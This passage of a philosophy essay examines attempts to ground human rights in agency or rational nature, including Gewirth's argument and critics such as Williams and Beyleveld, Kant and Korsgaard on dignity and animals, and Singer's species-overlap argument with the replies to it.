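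The effect is visible in *Theory GewirthArgument*, the file that contains the full proof. The line concluding that freedom and well-being are good for the agent does not use the premise that she acts for a purpose. In this system, every individual has the right, whether or not they are an agent. Gewirth's own argument does not have this fault, and someone could probably repair the formal version. But a proof assistant cannot detect this kind of fault, because it checks what follows from the premises, not whether the premises have their intended meaning.

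### From "I need this" to "I have a right to this"

Most critics of Gewirth accept that Agnes needs freedom and well-being and has reason to protect them, but they object to the step from there to a claim of rights. MacIntyre grants that she must want these things, but he points out that claiming a right to something is different from claiming to need it. If Agnes has a right to her freedom, Brian ought not to take it away, but this doesn't follow if she only needs it. And someone who claims a right because of a certain feature must grant the right to everyone else with that feature, whereas someone who wants or needs a thing does not have to want others to have it.

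MacIntyre adds that claims to rights make sense only where a society has established rules of a certain kind, which many societies have lacked. He compares claiming a right without such rules to presenting a cheque in a society without money. This part of his criticism seems to ask too much of Gewirth, who at this stage uses "a right" to mean only that other people ought not to interfere. Agnes can think that Brian ought not to lock her in his cellar whether or not her society has an institution of rights. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* describes how its author first assumed that MacIntyre's objections were decisive, but came to think that MacIntyre had rejected a position Gewirth did not hold. Even so, the gap between needing something and having a right to it does not depend on MacIntyre's claim about social rules.

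The English philosopher Bernard Williams examined that gap more closely in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He accepts the last step, that if being an agent gave Agnes a right, it would give Brian one too. But he denies that she has to claim a right in the first place. Agnes and Brian may each reasonably demand that others leave them free. It does not follow that either has a reason to do what the other demands, because one person's reasons "are not in themselves reasons for another's doing anything".

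Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, replies that Williams refutes an argument Gewirth never gave. Williams starts from what Agnes necessarily *wants*, and wants do not carry over from one person to another. Beyleveld instead starts from the claim that Agnes must accept, simply because she is an agent, that she *ought* to defend her freedom and well-being unless she is willing to damage her own ability to act. She must also recognise that Brian ought to defend his for the same reason. If she then locks him up, she prevents him from doing what she agrees he ought to do.

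It is not clear why that should stop her. Two chess players can each accept that the other ought to protect their own queen, and for the same reason, since both are trying to win. Yet neither ought to refrain from taking the other's queen. Beyleveld could reply that people can avoid playing chess but not being agents. But even if everyone were forced to play chess, the players would have no reason to spare each other's queens.

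Beyleveld also makes what he calls the argument for dialectically necessary mutual recognition. Agnes must accept that only Brian can decide whether he should go on defending his freedom, because he might be willing to give it up. If she locked him in the cellar, she would replace his will with her own on a matter she has agreed is his to decide. An earlier critic, Colin Davies, had suggested a way out. If an earthquake trapped Brian, Agnes would stop thinking that he ought to defend his freedom, since he no longer could, and she might do the same after trapping him herself. Beyleveld answers that an earthquake has no will, whereas Agnes would be making what Brian ought to do depend on her will.

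This answer deals with the earthquake but not with an ambiguity in "up to Brian alone". The phrase may mean that only Brian's wishes determine whether *he* has reason to defend his freedom, which Agnes must accept if she accepts the corresponding claim about herself. Or it may mean that nobody else is entitled to decide what happens to him. The second reading is the right Beyleveld is trying to establish, and it does not follow from the first.

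Williams also argued that if wanting freedom were enough for Agnes to claim a right to it, she could just as well claim a right to succeed in her particular projects, which she wants at least as much. On that reasoning, she would have a right to Brian's silver. Beyleveld rightly replies that Agnes can give up any particular purpose, and the silver matters only while she wants it, but she needs freedom and well-being whatever she pursues. This difference explains which things she would claim rights to, but not why she must claim any.

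Williams also suggested that Agnes need not lay down any rule. She certainly would not grant others a right to imprison her, but she could regard imprisoning her as neither permissible nor impermissible and hope that nobody does it. Beyleveld considers whether she could hold that others must interfere with her freedom, that they have a right to, that they must not, or that no rule applies. He argues that the last position would allow her not to oppose interference, which she has to oppose, so she must hold that it is impermissible. But a person can oppose an action without thinking that the other person may not do it. A chess player has to resist the loss of her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent is breaking a rule by trying to take it. Williams seems to be right that Agnes could see her dealings with Brian in the same way.

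Andrew Chitty accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that Agnes must claim rights, but disputes what this commits her to granting Brian. Beyleveld and Bos (2009), in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth’s Argument*, report that he considers her claim relative to her because it rests on her own prudence. In Beyleveld's later account of the objection, Agnes claims her rights for the sake of her own agency, so when she extends the claim to Brian, she grants only that his freedom deserves protection as far as *her* agency requires it. On this view, a burglar would be consistent if she respected Brian's freedom only when it was useful to her.

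Beyleveld and Bos reply that Agnes relies on prudence only because every agent has to reason from ends to means. They argue that this requirement comes before her prudence and has nothing to do with Agnes in particular. Beyleveld adds that she cannot understand herself as the particular agent she is without understanding herself as *an* agent, one among others. This is plausible, but people can all be required to judge from their own position without reaching the same judgements. Everyone who says "I am here" says something true for the same reason, but Agnes does not have to agree that Brian is where she is.

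Beyleveld (2011) has since offered another argument, in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*. He supposes that an agent, Agnes, happens to be impartial and treats Brian's need for freedom as if it were her own. She would then have to grant Brian a right to his freedom. But she has only taken the attitude towards his need that she already had to take towards hers. Beyleveld concludes that her attitude towards her own need must already have amounted to claiming a right. He thinks this refutes all scepticism about the step.

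The argument doesn't account for who has to act. When Agnes thinks about her own need, she concludes that *Agnes* ought to protect Agnes's freedom. If she becomes impartial, she concludes that *Agnes* ought to protect Brian's freedom as well, so both duties are hers. To claim a right for herself, she would have to conclude that *Brian* ought to protect or at least respect her freedom, and the example doesn't show that she concluded this before becoming impartial.

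None of these replies seems to show that needing something gives a person a right to it. Beyleveld does show that someone who already believes all agents should be treated impartially, and who accepts the early steps, has good reason to accept Gewirth's principle. He applies this to the Universal Declaration, arguing that anyone who accepts equality in dignity and rights must interpret human rights in line with the principle. This gives supporters of the Declaration more of a foundation than its drafters did, but it relies on a moral premise. Gewirth avoided such arguments because they do not bind someone who rejects impartiality, as a burglar may well do.

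### Agents who are not human, and humans who are not agents

Even if every step works, the rights belong to agents and not to human beings as such. An intelligent being of another species would have them if it acted for its own purposes. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also cite a 2014 proposal by András Kornai to use Gewirth's principle to constrain advanced AI. Kornai assumes that a machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

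Gewirth's argument covers "prospective" agents, so Agnes keeps her rights while she is asleep. He held that beings that are only partly or potentially agents, such as infants, people with severe cognitive disabilities and many animals, have the rights in proportion to how close they are to being agents. This leaves it unclear how to compare the newborn with the pig, because the pig is closer to being an agent in what it can do now, while the newborn is closer in what she will be able to do in a few years.

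The reasoning behind the proportions is doubtful as well. According to Gewirth, Agnes has to claim her rights because she would contradict herself if she did not. A newborn makes no claims that she could contradict, and it is hard to see why a being that is halfway to making such claims should have half of the rights. Beyleveld accepted Gewirth's view at first but now calls the reasoning invalid. He thinks that the argument yields only rights that their holder can waive, as Agnes does if she lets a surgeon operate on her. Since a being that is not an agent cannot waive anything, it cannot have these rights even in part.

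Beyleveld offers such beings protection in two other ways. The first is that some duties concerning them are owed to agents. For example, if Agnes hurts Brian's baby, she may violate Brian's rights. Beyleveld admits that this protection depends on other people's attitudes and relationships, so it would do little for a baby nobody cared about.

The other way is to argue from precaution. Agnes cannot know for certain that even Brian is an agent, because she has only his behaviour as evidence. But if she mistakenly treats him as an agent, she violates nobody's rights, whereas if she mistakenly treats him as a thing, she does what the principle absolutely forbids. So she must treat whatever behaves like an agent as one. She also owes something to beings that do not behave like agents, since they might still be agents, and she owes them more the closer their behaviour comes to an agent's. For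 example, she has at least some duty not to cause a dog debilitating pain. When interests conflict, Beyleveld would in principle multiply the strength of each by the likelihood that its owner is an agent, though he concedes that this would be hard to do objectively.

He sorts humans and animals by whether they behave like agents. He is unsure about chimpanzees and dolphins. Cats, dogs, horses and pigs are probably not agents, as far as anyone can tell. Human foetuses and people in a persistent vegetative state certainly do not behave like agents, and neither do some people with very severe cognitive disabilities. He places this last group further from apparent agency than a cat. He concludes that animals must have at least some protection too. By this test a newborn would rank below a pig, unless her future counts as evidence that she is an agent now.

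Precaution also seems to be the wrong reason for protecting a baby. Most people think hurting her is wrong because of what it does to her, and they would think so even if they were certain she could not yet form a purpose. On Beyleveld's account, their duty to the baby herself would rest on the remote possibility that she can.

Beyleveld recognises that his scheme conflicts with the idea that all human beings have all human rights equally, and says, "so much the worse for the UDHR". He also thinks, as Baroody did in 1948, that the Declaration has its own problem, because not every member of the human species has reason and conscience. He suggests reading Article 1 as a statement about human beings "viewed in terms of the capacities of the human species". That reading would include newborns and people with severe disabilities, but on the basis of what other members of their species can do,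 which Gewirth's argument gives Agnes no reason to care about.

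## Kant and Korsgaard on the worth of rational beings

Nearly two hundred years before Gewirth, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant also tried to derive morality from what any rational being must accept about itself. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant states a principle that philosophers call the Formula of Humanity. Under this principle, we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as a means".

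Kant forbids treating people merely as means, so he allows some ways of using them. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to this and earns a living by it. Kant's own example of treating someone merely as a means is a false promise. Someone who borrows money without intending to repay it has a plan that the lender could not share, because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it. Kant also thinks that if other people are ends in themselves, we should not just leave them alone but help them achieve their aims as far as we can.

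### The argument in the *Groundwork*

Kant looks for something whose worth does not depend on what anyone happens to want. This rules out the things we desire, since coffee would be worth nothing if nobody wanted it. He also rules out the desires themselves, and even says that every rational being must wish to be free of them. Natural beings without reason, which he calls "things", have worth only as means. This leaves rational beings, whom he calls "persons".

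Kant then argues that each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being thinks of its existence in the same way, on what he calls "the same rational ground". So the principle is objective, not just one that each of us applies to himself, and everyone must treat every rational being as an end.

In a footnote, Kant calls the claim about other rational beings a postulate and says he will give the grounds for it in the book's last section, where he argues that rational beings have to think of themselves as free. He also admits that he has not yet shown that there is a categorical imperative, a command that binds people regardless of what they want. So far he argues only that if there is one, something must have absolute worth, and that only rational beings could have it. A sceptic may answer that perhaps nothing has absolute worth.

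### Price and dignity

Kant says that everything has either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, an equivalent can replace it. Skill and hard work have a market price, and wit has an "affective price" because people enjoy it. Whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. A farmer whose pig dies can buy another just as good, but nothing could replace a person in this way. For Kant, an owner's feeling that nothing could replace a much-loved dog would show only how much the dog matters to the owner.

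Kant thinks dignity comes from autonomy, the ability to live by moral laws that one gives oneself. He therefore says that humanity has dignity "insofar as it is capable of morality". A translator's note to the *Groundwork* explains that "humanity" here means the ability to set ends, find means to them and combine them into a whole, and is equivalent to "rational nature". It does not mean the human species. Kant says the rule against lying holds for all rational beings, and warns against deriving morality from "the particular quality of human nature". Rational beings from another planet would therefore have the same dignity as we do. But a newborn cannot yet set ends or follow moral laws, so it is unclear whether she has humanity in Kant's sense.

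### The "fact of reason"

Kant wanted morality to depend on reason, not revelation. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (translated by Mary Gregor), he says that we must compare even "the Holy One of the Gospel" with our own ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy. He later took a similar view of the voice that told Abraham to sacrifice his son. But it is not clear that he thought reason could *prove* the moral law.

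In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant writes that "the objective reality of the moral law cannot be proved by any deduction". He says the law is given to us as a "fact of reason", which we do not learn from experience. When we consider what to do, he thinks, we are directly aware that the law binds us. From this awareness he infers that we are free, since we could not be bound by a law we were unable to follow. In the *Groundwork* he had apparently argued instead from freedom to the moral law.

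In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, Beyleveld describes the dispute over whether Kant changed his mind. Since a 1960 paper by Dieter Henrich, many scholars have thought that Kant gave up trying to justify morality from a morally neutral starting point. Onora O'Neill and Pauline Kleingeld deny this, although O'Neill does not think that the fact of reason justifies the moral law. Beyleveld believes that Kant kept the same argument throughout, and that the "fact" is something agents must accept to understand what it is to be an agent. He points out that Kant says the later book presupposes the earlier one, and that the remark about deduction concerns only theoretical reason, which is about what exists rather than what to do.

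Beyleveld may be right about that remark. But Kant adds that the law's role in establishing freedom is enough to "take the place of any a priori justification" (one that does not depend on experience). Beyleveld has to read this, too, as a claim about theoretical knowledge, which Kant does not say there. It seems more natural to think that Kant was offering a substitute for a proof. If so, his justification ends in a direct awareness that we are under an obligation, which is close to what Price called intuition. Like Price's view, it would fall outside justification by reason alone.

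### Korsgaard's regress argument

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard rebuilt Kant's argument so that it starts from something even a sceptic does every day, which is to make choices. She first published her version in 1986 and developed it in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates it and replies to her critics. Suppose that Clara gets up early on a Saturday to swim in a lake. Applied to her, the argument runs:

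1. Clara takes the swim to be worth the trouble, or she would not go.
2. Its worth must come from somewhere, and it does not come from the swim itself, which would be worth nothing if nobody cared about swimming.
3. Her desire to swim does not settle the matter, because she also wants to stay in bed and can ask which desire to act on.
4. So the swim gets its worth from the fact that she has chosen it for a reason.
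5. So she must value herself, as a being who can make things worth pursuing by choosing them.
6. So she must value everyone else who can do the same.

It is a regress argument because it traces the worth of each thing back to something further, until it reaches the person who chooses. Sextus would call this stopping point a bare assumption, but Korsgaard thinks anyone who acts must accept it.

In her 1996 version, Korsgaard adds that people act on practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. Clara may visit her father because she is his daughter, or train hard because she belongs to a swimming club. She could give up either identity, but without any such identity she would have no reasons to act. Korsgaard concludes that in valuing any of them, Clara also values the human nature that makes her need them.

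Clara could object as early as the second step that enjoyment is good whether or not anyone chooses it, and that the swim is worth the trouble because she will enjoy it. Korsgaard rejects this kind of view because she thinks that things have value only because someone values them. Paul Guyer doubts that Korsgaard can avoid relying on such a view. According to Erkan's (2025) summary in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, Guyer objects that even if Clara has to value her rational nature to be rational, she can still ask why she should care about being rational. Guyer thinks that Korsgaard would have to answer that rationality is objectively valuable, which is what she set out to show.

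### Must Clara value herself, and must she value you?

Step 5 seems to rely on a general rule that whatever gives other things their value must itself have value. The rule is false. Medicine would have no value if nobody fell ill, but illness is not valuable.

Korsgaard now says she does not need the rule. She argues that to value a person is just to treat that person's interests or choices as worth something. Clara treats her own interest in swimming as worth acting on only because it is hers, and this is already a way of valuing herself.

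That is a better argument, but it has a weaker conclusion, that Clara values herself. Another critic, Andrea Sangiovanni, objects that Korsgaard has not explained why rational nature *is* valuable. Korsgaard would probably answer that there is no further fact about value beyond what beings like us must value. Even so, thinking that your swim is worth an early start is very different from thinking that you have a dignity above any price, since people with a very low opinion of themselves still act on their desires, such as eating when they are hungry.

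At step 6 Korsgaard faces a difficulty that she and Williams had both raised against Gewirth. In a passage that Beyleveld quotes in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, she says that consistency can make me admit that your desires are reasons for you, but cannot "force me to share in your reasons".

Korsgaard's solution in 1996 was to deny that reasons are private. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that nobody could have a language that only they could understand, and Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, must be something people can share. She imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it, not just dislike it. You would think that your tormentor had an obligation to stop, just because you are someone. The stranger is someone too, so by Korsgaard's reasoning you have the same obligation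 to stop.

However, people can understand a reason without having to act on it. A general who reads the enemy's orders may see exactly why they want a bridge, but this gives him no reason to let them have it. The appeal to resentment is more persuasive, since almost everyone would resent such treatment. But to resent it is already to believe that the other person has wronged you. A tormentor who would only dislike the pain does not have this belief, and Korsgaard has not shown that he contradicts himself. (Beyleveld thinks that her argument addresses a different question, which is why we should treat a being that behaves like an agent as one.)

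In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard compares humanity with citizenship. If I say that I may vote here because I am a citizen, I must accept that any other citizen may vote here too. Similarly, she argues, we each claim a standing to decide which ends are worth pursuing, and we base that claim on our ability to make rational choices. We must therefore grant the same standing to everyone else who has that ability. Korsgaard contrasts this with valuing a property such as intelligence, since someone could perhaps value her own intelligence without caring about other people's.

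The comparison works for voting because the citizens of a country share a constitution, which gives each of them a say in the same decisions. Clara could instead compare herself and other people to separate countries. The Danish government has authority in Denmark because the Danes elected it, and it must accept that the Swedish government has authority in Sweden for the same reason, but it does not have to do what the Swedish government decides. Korsgaard could reply that Clara also makes claims on other people, because she expects them not to interfere with her and to help her if she gets into difficulty in the lake. Most of us expect this, but Clara could merely hope for it, as Williams suggested, without thinking that anyone owes it to her. Korsgaard grants that people might raise many concerns about this argument.

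Erkan defends a modified version of Korsgaard's view against Guyer, Sangiovanni and Rae Langton. Erkan wants to explain what is wrong with paternalism, or overriding people's decisions for their own good, and observes that theories of autonomy all assume that autonomous choices are valuable. That assumption may be a reasonable starting point against someone who wants to run Clara's life for her. But if Clara values only her own choices, she does not share the assumption and would need a further argument to accept it.

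### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's objection applies to both Korsgaard and Gewirth, even if they are right about what every agent must accept. In a passage quoted in Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Enoch imagines someone who accepts that she cannot count as an agent without certain aims or commitments, but who does not mind. She says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", which is something very like an agent but without those aims or commitments. The rules of chess bind you if you are playing chess, but they do not give you a reason to play. If agency is similar, its requirements bind only those who have some other reason to be agents, and neither Korsgaard nor Gewirth has supplied one.

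Ferrero replies that nobody can step outside agency to question it. You can stop playing chess and ask whether the game is worth your time. But if you ask whether to be an agent, you are weighing reasons for and against doing something, which is what agents do. You can leave agency for a while by deciding to go to sleep, but you are still an agent when you decide. So a shmagent who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent.

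Leffler (2019) agrees that becoming a shmagent would be self-defeating for an agent, but argues that the reply ignores shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to enter. Such a being is hard to imagine, because considering whether to do something seems to require agency. *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant’s Maxim of Reason* offers a simpler answer. Someone who does not care about what she must accept as an agent merely does not care that she ought to do certain things, and it may still be true that she ought to do them. This seems right, provided that Kant, Gewirth or Korsgaard has shown that she ought to.

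Ferrero's reply does not help with that. He takes agency to be the ability to act on reasons and to discuss them with others, and anyone who takes part in an argument needs this ability. But a burglar can have it too, and Ferrero says explicitly that he is not trying to show that particular norms can be derived from agency. Even if he is right that Clara cannot avoid being an agent, she may still be able to avoid valuing other people.

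### From rational beings to animals

Kant believed we have no duties *to* animals. He thought we ought to be kind to them, but that we owe this to ourselves, because cruelty to animals makes people more likely to be cruel to one another. Philosophers call such duties indirect. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard's 2018 book on animals, gives the example of a man who hits a dog with a skillet. On Kant's view, he does not wrong the dog, but he may become more violent towards people. If hitting the dog made him calmer and kinder to his family, Kant's objection would no longer apply, although most people would still think he had wronged the dog.

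Korsgaard (2022) argues in *Précis of fellow creatures* that this part of Kant's view is incoherent. If animals are enough like us that people can be cruel to them, then whatever makes cruelty to people wrong also makes cruelty to animals wrong.

Korsgaard also argues that Kant overlooked one of two senses in which we regard ourselves as ends in ourselves. In the active sense, Clara is an end in herself because she makes laws for herself and others through her choices, which only rational beings can do. In the passive sense, she is a creature whose good is worth pursuing. When Clara goes to the dentist with toothache, she treats something that is bad *for her* as bad absolutely, so that she and others have reason to stop it. Toothache is bad for her because things can go well or badly for her, as they can for pigs. Korsgaard concludes that we must treat the good of animals as absolutely valuable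 too. In *Fellow Creatures*, a review of the book, Sebo (2019) summarizes her conclusion as the claim that if you value anything at all, you must value all sentient beings as ends.

A defender of Kant might answer that Clara's toothache matters only because a rational being has decided that it does. Korsgaard agrees that only rational beings can claim that their good matters absolutely, but she denies that the claim has to be about rational beings alone. This seems right, since a parliament can pass laws to protect children even though children cannot vote.

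Another review of *Fellow Creatures* calls the details of this argument "a little murky". The argument also has the same weakness as step 6, because Clara might care about her own toothache and nobody else's. But if Clara's toothache matters because it is bad for her, anyone who thinks Korsgaard has solved this problem for human strangers will find it hard to explain why the solution does not extend to pigs.

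Critics of Kant often point out that infants have moral standing although they are not rational. Korsgaard replies that an infant is the same kind of being as an adult, at an early stage of life. Likewise, an adult with dementia *should* be able to reason but cannot. She thinks that moral standing belongs to the subject of a whole life. This covers a newborn who will grow up to reason, but it is less clear why a child who will never be able to reason "should" be able to. On Korsgaard's later view, such a child has moral standing anyway, for the same reason a pig does, which is that things can already go well or badly for her.

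Korsgaard does not think that the newborn matters more, either. She holds that whatever is important must be important *to* someone, and that there is no point of view from which we could rank human beings above other animals. According to another review of *Fellow Creatures*, she agrees with utilitarians that all sentient creatures have moral standing but rejects their practice of adding up benefits across creatures. She concludes that we should not eat animals, even those from humane farms, or use them in scientific experiments.

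Korsgaard can still say that people have some claims that pigs lack, such as a claim that others respect their choices. Perhaps a newborn has this claim too, as someone who will make choices later. But people have it because they are rational, not because they are human, and Korsgaard also grants the pig a claim not to be killed for food. Kant's own argument covers all rational beings, human or not, and leaves the newborn's position uncertain. Korsgaard's later argument clearly covers the newborn, but for reasons that also cover the pig.

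## Whether membership in the human species can itself justify rights

Gewirth, Kant and Korsgaard each base rights on something a being can do or undergo, and none of their arguments covers all humans and only humans. Peter Singer thinks no argument of this kind could. His *Animal Liberation* (1975) popularized the word "speciesism" as the name of a prejudice like racism. In this report, the word means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species, whether or not that is wrong.

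### Singer's argument

Consider four beings. Ruth is a bus driver, and Ada is her newborn daughter. Ruth's brother Tom is forty and has had a profound cognitive disability all his life. He enjoys music and knows his sister, but he has never used language or made a plan, and doctors have never found the cause. The fourth is a pig on a nearby farm, and we can suppose that it reasons about as well as Tom does. Most people think that Ruth, Ada and Tom have a right to life and that the pig does not. Singer's argument against them, with every step written out, runs:

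1. If all human beings have a moral status that no other animal has, they have it because of some ability or because of their species as such.
2. Any ability that all human beings have, some other animals have too.
3. Any ability that only human beings have, some human beings lack.
4. So no ability marks off all human beings and only them.
5. Species as such is no more relevant to moral status than race.
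6. So it is not true that all human beings have a moral status that no other animal has.

Philosophers call steps 2 to 4 the argument from species overlap. Ruth, Ada and Tom can all feel pain, but so can the pig. Ruth can make promises and no pig can, but Ada and Tom cannot make them either. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, considers other traits, such as a moral sense, which psychopaths lack, and tool use, which beavers and crows share. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, uses the same problem to argue that human worth must come from God. Short versions of the overlap argument leave out premise 1, but most of Singer's opponents reject that premise. They think Tom's status depends on something other than his abilities or the bare fact of his species.

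Jaquet gives two arguments for premise 5. One uses a thought experiment by Richard Dawkins, in which a man holds his father's hand, the father holds the grandfather's, and so on back to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. Wherever we drew the line between humans and their ancestors, we could just as well have drawn it a generation earlier, and Jaquet thinks nobody's importance can depend on an arbitrary choice. This argument seems to prove too much, because it would apply equally to reasoning and self-awareness, which also evolved gradually. His other argument is that species is a fact about the body, like skin colour or number of legs, and that such facts do not matter morally in themselves. That is plausible, but someone who doubts premise 5 will probably doubt this too.

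Singer's principle, as Hopster (2019) explains in *The Speciesism Debate*, is that we must give equal weight to similar interests, which does not mean treating all four alike. Ruth and the pig have a similar interest in not being burned, but only Ruth has plans for next year. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Singer says it need not be speciesist to think it worse to kill a normal human being who wants to go on living. He applies the term to the claim that killing a human being is *always* worse. In *Speciesism and moral status*, Singer recommends giving up the belief that all human life has equal value.

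Comparing Tom with a pig offends many people, with some reason. The philosopher Alice Crary describes how people in Europe and the English-speaking world used such comparisons to urge the abuse and killing of disabled people. Brison (2021), in *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities*, shares Singer's aim of raising the standing of animals but argues that the comparison does not achieve it. Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, sees no reason to assume that any human being lacks the abilities in question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, McMahan answers that some very probably do, since a brain can stop developing at any stage. Kittay's doubt is good reason to be cautious about Tom, because observers often underestimate people who do not speak. But premise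 3 does not depend on him, since Ada certainly cannot make promises or plans yet.

### What Ada will be able to do

In a year or two, Ada will probably start to talk. If full moral status (the status of a typical adult) requires only the potential to reason, Ruth has that status because she can already reason, and Ada has it because she will be able to. The pig lacks it, and so does Tom, because he will never be able to reason.

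The American philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the potential to qualify for a right does not give someone that right. A medical student is a potential doctor, but she may not prescribe drugs. Feinberg is right about such rights, but Ada's potential might give her a different kind of claim. If she dies now, she loses the whole life she would have had, and her parents could reasonably think this makes her death worse than a pig's.

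McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* presents a harder problem for the view that the potential to become a person gives a being rights. Suppose scientists could insert genes into a dog that made new brain tissue grow, so that it understood a little more each month. After several years, it would be a person in the philosophers' sense, a self-conscious being that can reason, and it would have developed about as gradually as a child does. If the technique existed, every ordinary dog would have the potential to be a person, and presumably so would every pig. Yet it is hard to believe that pigs would acquire a right to life as soon as scientists perfected the technique.

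Defenders of potential can say that Ada's potential is intrinsic to her, while the pig's would come from outside. McMahan thinks this is only a difference of degree. Ada needs years of food, care and conversation before she can reason. A baby with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria also needs a special diet to avoid severe disability, but nobody thinks her life matters less until a doctor prescribes it. Still, the diet lets the baby's own brain develop, whereas the new genes would give the dog a different sort of brain. That difference is large, even if it is one of degree, and it may be enough to distinguish Ada from the pig.

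### Belonging to a kind that reasons

To include Tom, some philosophers look at what human beings can normally do. Carl Cohen, an American philosopher, defended experiments on animals in 1986 by arguing that rights belong to a kind of being and do not depend on tests of individual ability. Scanlon holds that we must be able to justify our actions at least to beings "of a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes", meaning attitudes that respond to reasons, such as beliefs and intentions. Ruth, Ada and Tom all belong to such a kind, but the pig does not. This view rejects premise 1 without treating species as important in itself, because Martians who could normally reason would have the same status as we do. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), a reply to Shelly Kagan, Singer accepts that such a view is not speciesist and notes that it is common in natural law ethics.

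But it is unclear why other people's abilities should settle how we ought to treat Tom. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) calls the view a "dubious combination of ideas", and McMahan compares it to alchemy, because it turns facts about some individuals into moral demands concerning others. Nobody gets a driving licence because the rest of her class passed the test. Suppose also that McMahan's dog has had its treatment and can now reason. It still belongs to a kind that does not normally reason. Scanlon's words "at least" allow him to include the dog because of its own abilities. But then an individual's own abilities count if it has them, and its kind's abilities count if it does not. It is hard to see a reason for the second rule except that it gives the right answer about Tom.

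The best reason to think that being human can itself justify rights may be that a being's kind affects what counts as a misfortune for it. Being unable to talk is a misfortune for Tom but not for the pig, just as being unable to fly is a misfortune for a swallow but not for the pig. Defenders of this view think speech would still be normal for human beings if a disease took it away from most people, so by "normal" they do not mean average. *Species and speciesism* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, challenges such ideas by arguing that many popular defences of speciesism assume accounts of variation within and between species that are incompatible with Darwinism. Darwinians see variation as what natural selection works on, not as deviation from a true type. A defender could perhaps use a looser idea of misfortune. But Tom's misfortune seems to be a reason to help him,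 and it does not obviously give him a higher status than the pig.

The view is more attractive as a rule for legislators. Fasel (2025), in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, proposes that the law should grant rights by species, for other species as well as ours. Tom would have the same basic rights as Ruth, and every pig would have whatever rights the law gave to pigs. One of Fasel's main rivals, the British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, thinks that all sentient beings have equal moral worth, and answers Fasel in *In defence of sentient rights* (2026). Cochrane's theory gives Ruth, Ada, Tom and the pig equal worth because all four can feel. Fasel objects that it leaves out human beings who cannot feel anything, and doubts that sentience is the all-or-nothing property that equality seems to require.

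Fasel calls this proposal a practical solution, not a theoretical one. It is a sensible way to protect Tom, just as it is sensible to let everyone vote at eighteen without testing their judgement. But legislators have a reason for the voting age, which is that most eighteen-year-olds can judge well enough to vote. To give Tom the same rights as Ruth, they would need a reason that applies to him.

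### A rational nature in every human being

The American philosophers Patrick Lee and Robert George, who defend natural law theory, think that Tom's status does depend on Tom. They hold that every human being has, from the beginning of life, a rational nature that includes a basic or "root" capacity to reason and choose freely. Ruth can use this capacity, Ada needs time to develop it, and something wrong in Tom's brain prevents him from using it. The pig does not have it. Lee and George therefore reject premise 3, because every human being has this capacity and, at least among the animals we know, only human beings do.

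Their account also explains why people have equal rights. If rights depended on the ability to reason, which comes in degrees, we might expect clever people to have more of them. But this account bases rights on a rational nature, which does not come in degrees, so Ruth has no more of it than Ada or Tom.

It is less clear what it means to say that Tom has a capacity he could never use. A pianist with a broken wrist can still play in one sense, because she will play again when it heals. But if Tom's brain never had the structures that reasoning requires, there is nothing to heal. Saying that he has a rational nature then seems to mean only that he belongs to a kind that reasons, which is Cohen's view again. If it means that scientists might one day give him the missing structures, the same might be true of the pig.

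Lee and George might answer that the treatment would turn the pig into a different being, whereas Tom would still be Tom. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, rejects a similar claim about a dog. He argues that the dog would still be the same being because it would continue the same biological life and have the same basic capacity for consciousness, just as you are the same being as the newborn you once were. To reject this argument, Lee and George have to say that gaining the power to reason is a different sort of change from any Ada will go through.

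No observation could show whether Tom has a rational nature in their sense. Jaquet admits that the overlap argument does not work against claims like this, and offers another that he thinks defeats every defence of speciesism based on a feature other than species. He holds that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that same feature. He imagines a planet where all the bald inhabitants are sad and all the hairy ones are happy. If sad people deserved extra concern, we could favour the bald ones for being sad, but it would still be wrong to favour them for being bald. Likewise, people who favour Tom over the pig because he is human cannot justify this by appealing to his rational nature.

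Jaquet may well be right about what moves most people. But Lee and George can say that they protect Tom because he has a rational nature, and that his being human is only their evidence for it. Jaquet accepts that someone who uses species as evidence for another feature is not discriminating by species, so his argument doesn't show that Lee and George are wrong about Tom.

### Genes and what might have been

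Matthew Liao, a philosopher at New York University, argues that a being has full moral status if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, roughly the genes it would need to develop into a being that can act morally. A biologist could in principle find this basis. Ruth and Ada have these genes and the pig does not. Tom has them if, for example, a lack of oxygen at birth caused his disability. If the cause is genetic, Liao has to decide whether Tom lacks the basis or has it along with a fault that blocks its effects, and it is not obvious how to tell. Almost all human embryos also have the basis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a supporter of Liao who wants to permit abortion must rely on a woman's right to stop sustaining the embryo with her body.

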